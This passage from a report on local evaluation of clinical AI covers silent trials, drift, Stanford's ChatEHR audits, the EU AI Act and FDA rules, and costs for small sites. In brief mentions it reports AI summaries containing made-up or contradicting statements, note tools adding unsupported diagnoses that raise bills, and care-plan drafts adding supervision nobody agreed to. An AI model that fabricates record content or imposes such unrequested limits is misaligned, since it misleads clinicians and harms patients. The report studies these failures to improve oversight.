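| Run a randomised trial in routine care | A large effect on patients, good or bad | Small effects, rare harms and long-term results |

Before using a model, a clinic needs to know what the benchmark assumes. Raman and colleagues want benchmark designers to publish a form, called a BenchmarkCard, stating who wrote the cases, whether the cases contain all the relevant facts, and whether the model's answer counts as the final decision. The clinic would then mark which of these assumptions hold for its own staff and patients. Nobody has yet tested whether the forms help.

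Penda ran its tool with the output hidden from some clinicians so it could compare them with clinicians who saw the output. A clinic could also run a tool with its output hidden before launch. Penda discovered only after launch that replies slowed when many clinicians used the tool at once. It would probably have found this earlier with a hidden run across all its clinics.

Passing a stage only allows a tool to move on to the next one. If a tool causes no serious harm in 300 supervised visits, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 1 in 100. The results also depend on who reviews the tool. Penda's own staff audited 100 uses of the first version and found no unsafe advice, while the physicians who later reviewed Penda's visits found potentially harmful recommendations in 7.8% of responses. That gap is too large to be chance, so the physicians probably applied a stricter standard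 or judged different output.

Raman and colleagues answer the objection that all this costs too much by pointing out that checking the task assumptions takes only small samples. A rural clinic could collect 50 real questions in a few weeks. Neither the clinic nor a care home could run a trial of 10,000 patients, so they would have to rely on trials elsewhere and check whether the outcome assumptions carry over, for example by counting how often their own staff follow the advice. Raman and colleagues suggest a public database of such trials, so that sites can find one with similar staff and patients.

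Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that only 2.5% of the publications they reviewed used a randomised, controlled or prospective design. Of the randomised trials that named a model, half didn't specify the version and 62% had tested a family of models that its developer no longer updates. Trials of current models weren't noticeably slower to appear than other studies of current models, so the researchers attribute the use of outdated models more to the choice of model than to the time a trial takes. They suggest designing trials so that the model can be replaced.

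Penda's tool can already send the same prompt to a different model. After changing models, a clinic should repeat the stages up to the hidden run, which are fairly cheap. Its findings on how staff respond to red alerts may still hold, because those responses depend partly on the design of the alerts and the length of the queue. But if the new model's alerts are more frequent or more persuasive, the clinic should repeat the supervised stage as well.

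## Local checks, and the rules and purchases that require them

A hospital has to test a system on its own patients, records and workflow, because a trial in another hospital can't show whether the system will read the local records correctly or send more alerts than the local nurses can answer. This testing, called local validation, starts with a written statement of who will see the output, for which patients, and how those users will respond, which testers need in order to decide what counts as an error.

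*Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* describes the rules at UW Health, a health system in Wisconsin. Staff test each predictive model on the system's own live data. Clinicians check that the outcome the model was trained to predict suits its intended use, which gives them a chance to object if a model meant to find the sickest patients predicts cost instead. UW Health also considers the alarm rate, fairness, cost-effectiveness and the effect on patients' health.

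### The silent run

A hidden run on current patients is also called a silent trial. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have a blockage. The model's AUROC had been 0.90, but it fell to 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than chance. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the split between left and right kidneys, and the image format had all changed. After they corrected for this, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two sets of silent-trial data. A test on old images in the old format couldn't have revealed the format problem.

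The site can also use the silent run to choose an alert threshold by trying several cut-offs on the stored scores and counting the alerts each would have sent per shift. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* recommends measuring net benefit at this stage and comparing results across patient groups. The overall figure may look acceptable even if an alert catches 80% of cases among English speakers and 50% among everyone else.

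*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a six-month silent trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. The model predicted how long children with heart conditions would stay, and researchers checked its accuracy every month, across 1,052 admissions. In *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence*, silent trials of models that predict patients' deterioration lasted from two weeks to ten months and averaged 4.4 months. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review that found no formal guidance on how to run a silent trial, so a buyer should ask what a vendor means by the term.

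### After launch

A system that passes a local check can still get worse as patients, treatments or records change, which is known as drift. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (Bielick, Awwad and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that followed four models across 1.83 million records for two and a half years. The models' accuracy declined gradually, most noticeably at one year.

A useful alert can also make its predictions look wrong. Suppose a sepsis alert prompts early antibiotics and the patient never becomes seriously ill. The record shows a high score and no sepsis, just like a false alarm. If the developer retrains the model on such records, it may learn to give similar patients low scores. The site should therefore record what staff did after each alert, so that reviewers can look for cases that treatment may have prevented.

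Updates need checks of their own. *A prebill control plane for record integrity*, which covers AI-assisted hospital notes, recommends a local review whenever someone changes the prompt, template, threshold or model version. It also suggests having a clinician or records specialist check statements in a sample of notes and calculating:

unsupported-statement rate = unsupported statements / (supported + unsupported statements)

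If a reviewer checks 200 statements and finds 180 supported, 10 unsupported and 10 impossible to judge, the rate of unsupported statements is 10/190, or 5.3%. A hospital that had set a limit of 3% would then investigate, restrict or pause the tool. Setting the limit in advance matters because staff who already depend on a tool will find reasons to keep it.

### Stanford's programme

Stanford Medicine, a US academic health system, built a tool called ChatEHR that puts a patient's record into a language model's prompt. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes how Stanford tests it. The tool has two forms, which need different checks.

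Seven "automations" each do one fixed task, such as finding patients who might be suitable for hospice care. For each new one, clinicians build a test set by labeling real cases with the right answers. Staff rerun the test whenever the underlying model changes, and periodically re-extract some of the same records to see whether the data feed has changed. Clinicians' later agreements and corrections also go into the test set.

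The other form is a chat window, where doctors can ask anything, so no fixed test can cover it. Stanford analyses the logs instead. In 719 summaries from the first three months, researchers found an average of 0.73 made-up statements and 1.60 statements that contradicted the record per summary. Half the summaries had at most one such error. User ratings would have been a poor substitute, since only about 5% of users gave any.

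Early testing also showed which tasks the AI wasn't ready for. In a pilot at an ear, nose and throat clinic, two-thirds of the summaries were usable. In another pilot, where the AI drafted shift summaries for nurses, only one-eighth were usable.

By the end of 2025, 1,075 of about 7,000 eligible clinicians had completed the training. Running the model for the chat window cost about $1,500 a month. At the $120 an hour that Stanford uses for a doctor's time, that would pay for 12.5 hours of labelling test cases, so staff probably cost much more than the model.

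Shah, Ambers and colleagues estimate first-year savings of $6 million for the whole programme. About $2.2 million of that comes from the chat window, assuming each query saves ten minutes. If each query saves three minutes, the figure falls to about $660,000. They also acknowledge that the saved minutes often come in fragments too short for other work.

### Five principles for local evaluation

Bielick and colleagues argue in *PLOS Digital Health* that evaluation should be local, task-specific, agile, reflective and community-partnered. They illustrate this by imagining the same scan-reading AI in two hospitals, a well-resourced academic centre and a community hospital where most patients lack insurance.

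| Principle | Academic centre | Community hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Local: test in the place of use | Uses its own scanners and mix of specialties | Includes portable and lower-quality scans |
| Task-specific: test the actual job | Tests the AI as a second reader for subspecialists | Tests it as the main support for general radiologists |
| Agile: keep testing and adjusting | Recalibrates when a new scanner arrives | Adjusts thresholds for seasonal disease |
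| Reflective: state whose values the test serves | Asks whether higher productivity helps radiologists or only revenue | Asks whether the AI improves access or replaces a radiologist it should hire |
| Community-partnered: share decisions with those affected | Sets up a patient board with members from varied backgrounds | Gives a community board power to veto the AI |

Stanford's checks already follow much of the first three principles, but the last two, reflective and community-partnered evaluation, would change more. Stanford's finance team chose cost savings, time savings and revenue as the categories for judging an automation's value. Reflective evaluators would notice that benefit to patients isn't among them, and evaluators partnered with the community would let patients help choose the categories. Community involvement is rare at present. Bielick and colleagues cite a review of 10,880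 publications on healthcare AI in which only 21 reported any.

The principles set no minimum accuracy for a system, and no trial has compared hospitals that follow them with hospitals that don't. If patients at the community hospital wait days for someone to read a scan, vetoing a mediocre AI could also leave them worse off. The board would need to know the hospital's current delays and errors as well as the AI's.

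### What the law and accreditors require

Article 10(4) of the EU's AI Act is the clearest legal duty to consider the setting. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, the data that developers use to train and test high-risk systems must take into account what is particular to the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of intended use. A developer selling a sepsis alert to rural French hospitals would struggle to justify using data only from large American hospitals.

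The duty falls on the developer and doesn't require a test at every hospital. It applies only "to the extent required by the intended purpose", and the developer writes that purpose. If the purpose is vague, such as "supports clinicians in primary care", it's debatable whether a clinic without a laboratory needs to be represented. A buyer could ask the developer to name the buyer's type of site in the stated purpose.

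Developers also have more time than the original law gave them. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses that the Act lists as high-risk and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, medical devices are in the 2028 group, a year later than planned, and must also meet existing device law. The industry body MedTech Europe (2026) had wanted them to be covered by device law alone.

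Systems on sale before those dates are mostly exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Developers therefore have a reason to launch early and put off major redesigns, even when local tests suggest one is needed.

Device law in the US also depends heavily on the developer's intended use, and in Britain software counts as a medical device only if its manufacturer gives it a medical purpose. In the US, a developer that makes a significant change to a cleared device normally needs new clearance, but since 2022 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had legal power to authorise a plan for specified changes in advance. Neither of these US rules requires a hospital to retest the device on its own patients. UW Health's committee doesn't necessarily review AI in an FDA-approved device if the hospital can't modify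 it and its performance is well established.

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit organisation, wrote guidance for hospitals that covers local testing. They did so under a partnership announced in June 2025 (Joint Commission, 2025). *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) summarises the guidance, which includes testing on local data, regular bias audits and asking vendors for their own bias results. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI* adds that monitoring should depend on the risk and the setting.

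None of this is compulsory. *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* describes the guidance as non-binding. The Joint Commission launched a certification for responsible AI use in 2026, but hospitals can choose whether to apply, according to 24x7's *Joint Commission Releases Voluntary Responsible Use AI Healthcare Certification*. The social care suppliers' pledge in England is also voluntary. Certification could still influence developers if enough hospitals want it and refuse products they can't test.

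### Chatbots without a medical purpose

Rules based on intended purpose work poorly for general chatbots. Under the AI Act's definition, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents determine a system's intended purpose. A general assistant usually has no medical purpose under this definition, unlike software sold for diagnosing pneumonia, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. It can therefore fall outside the high-risk duties for medical devices, including Article 10(4), though the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models.

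Sales claims count alongside disclaimers in deciding whether a product has a medical purpose. A company that advertises a chatbot as a way to diagnose a child's rash would find it hard to argue that the chatbot has none. A hospital that turns a general model into a high-risk triage tool can become responsible for the provider's duties.

A parent alone at night may therefore be using a product subject to fewer requirements to suit its setting than the software a radiologist uses with colleagues nearby. ECRI, a US patient safety organisation, ranks misuse of AI chatbots as the top health technology hazard for 2026, according to 24x7. Regulators could close part of the gap by looking at how people use a product as well as how its maker describes it. But they would then face the difficult question of how many health questions make a general assistant a medical one.

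### Who pays and who gains

Where the law doesn't require local checks, developers will do them mainly if buyers ask. Buyers' requests depend on how they earn and save money. Stanford's estimates for two of its automations show how these incentives can affect priorities.

| Automation | Staff time saved | Extra revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Finds patients who could move to a unit for less serious illness | About $100,000 a year | At least $2.4 million a year |
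| Finds patients who may be suitable for inpatient hospice care | About 6,570 hours a year | Hard to estimate, partly because there is no dedicated hospice unit |

The transfers earn money because they free beds for new admissions. That may also help the sicker patients who get those beds. But a hospital that chose which tools to improve by revenue would improve the transfer tool first, even if earlier hospice care did more for patients. It might also count every transfer as a success. A better target would include whether transferred patients had to return to the hospital.

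Payment by volume can also distort the choice of threshold. Suppose a scan-reading tool flags more harmless spots at a lower threshold, and each flag leads to another scan. A hospital paid per scan earns more, while one with a fixed budget loses money, and patients have the same unnecessary scans in both hospitals. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* warns that reported financial returns may combine savings in staff time with revenue from further procedures. It also found that formal economic evaluations are rare and that the usual models often leave out the cost of monitoring and retraining.

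AI-written notes raise a similar problem where a hospital's payment depends on the diagnoses it records. A tool that suggests extra diagnoses can increase the bill whether or not the patient has them. *A prebill control plane* proposes checking a sample of notes for unsupported statements before billing, which would protect the payer and keep false diagnoses out of the patient's record.

A focus on cost can also shift a target away from what the patient needs, as in the program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. A council that judges a care-planning tool by its savings could end up with one that recommends fewer hours of help. A focus on engagement creates a similar risk for chatbots, because a company that earns more when users return has little financial reason to prefer an answer that sends someone to a clinic and ends the conversation.

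Buyers can change some of these incentives through contracts. A hospital could make payment depend on passing a local test, require notice before every model update, and keep the right to end the contract if results fall below an agreed level. As with care plans, it should also report savings separately from results for patients.

### Whether small sites can afford it

The strongest practical objection to local validation is that a small clinic or care home can't do it for every product. Testing also continues after the purchase. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* describes UW Health's monitoring, which involves dashboards, a committee drawn from several professions and weekly reviews. If a hospital treats this as ordinary IT maintenance, it may not notice that the work is taking staff away from patients.

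Bielick and colleagues cite a survey in which 61% of US hospitals using predictive models had tested the models' accuracy on local data, and 44% had tested for bias. Well-resourced hospitals did so more often than rural ones. They accept that testing is expensive but say that vendors should supply ready-made testing tools and governments should fund shared facilities. They also question whether a site that can't evaluate AI safely should use it. That restriction is reasonable for a tool that could cause serious harm, but applying it to every tool would keep useful ones from the places with the fewest specialists.

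Even with enough money, a clinic may see too few cases to measure a model's detection rate precisely. At the rural clinic where 1% of patients have the disease, staff would need to follow about 2,000 patients to see 20 cases. If the model caught 16 of those 20, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. Thirty similar clinics could pool 600 cases and, if the model caught the same share, narrow the range to about 77–83%.

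However, pooling can miss a local failure. If the model catches 82% of cases at 29 clinics and 20% at the 30th, perhaps because that clinic records temperatures in a different unit, the average across equally sized clinics is still about 80%. Shared tests may also cover the wrong tasks. MedHELM is a Stanford-led collection of tests for medical language models. *Evaluating AI in context* (Armitage, 2025) presents it as a starting point, not an approval of a model or a guarantee of its accuracy. At Stanford, only 10 of the 20 most common tasks in ChatEHR's chat window matched a task in MedHELM.

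One solution is to run shared testing tools on local data. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* describes two examples from the American College of Radiology. AI-LAB lets departments test models on their own scans, and Assess-AI monitors how models perform in use. A department still needs someone to prepare the scans and interpret the results, but it doesn't have to design the test.

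Small sites could also share the work with a regional health service or a group of care providers, which would measure accuracy and compare patient groups, because those checks need many cases. Each clinic would then check only what differs there: whether the software reads the clinic's units and abbreviations correctly, whether it recommends drugs and tests the clinic has, and whether staff can keep up with the alerts. Spending an afternoon testing the software on 20 past cases could reveal an obvious fault of this kind, but probably not a rare one.

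A care home has even less capacity, but staff know the residents. They could compare ten AI-drafted care plans with what each resident says about their own life, and send any mistakes to the supplier and the group that runs the shared test. If several homes report that drafts keep adding supervision nobody agreed to, the group could add a criterion for this to the test, which would give every supplier a reason to fix the problem.
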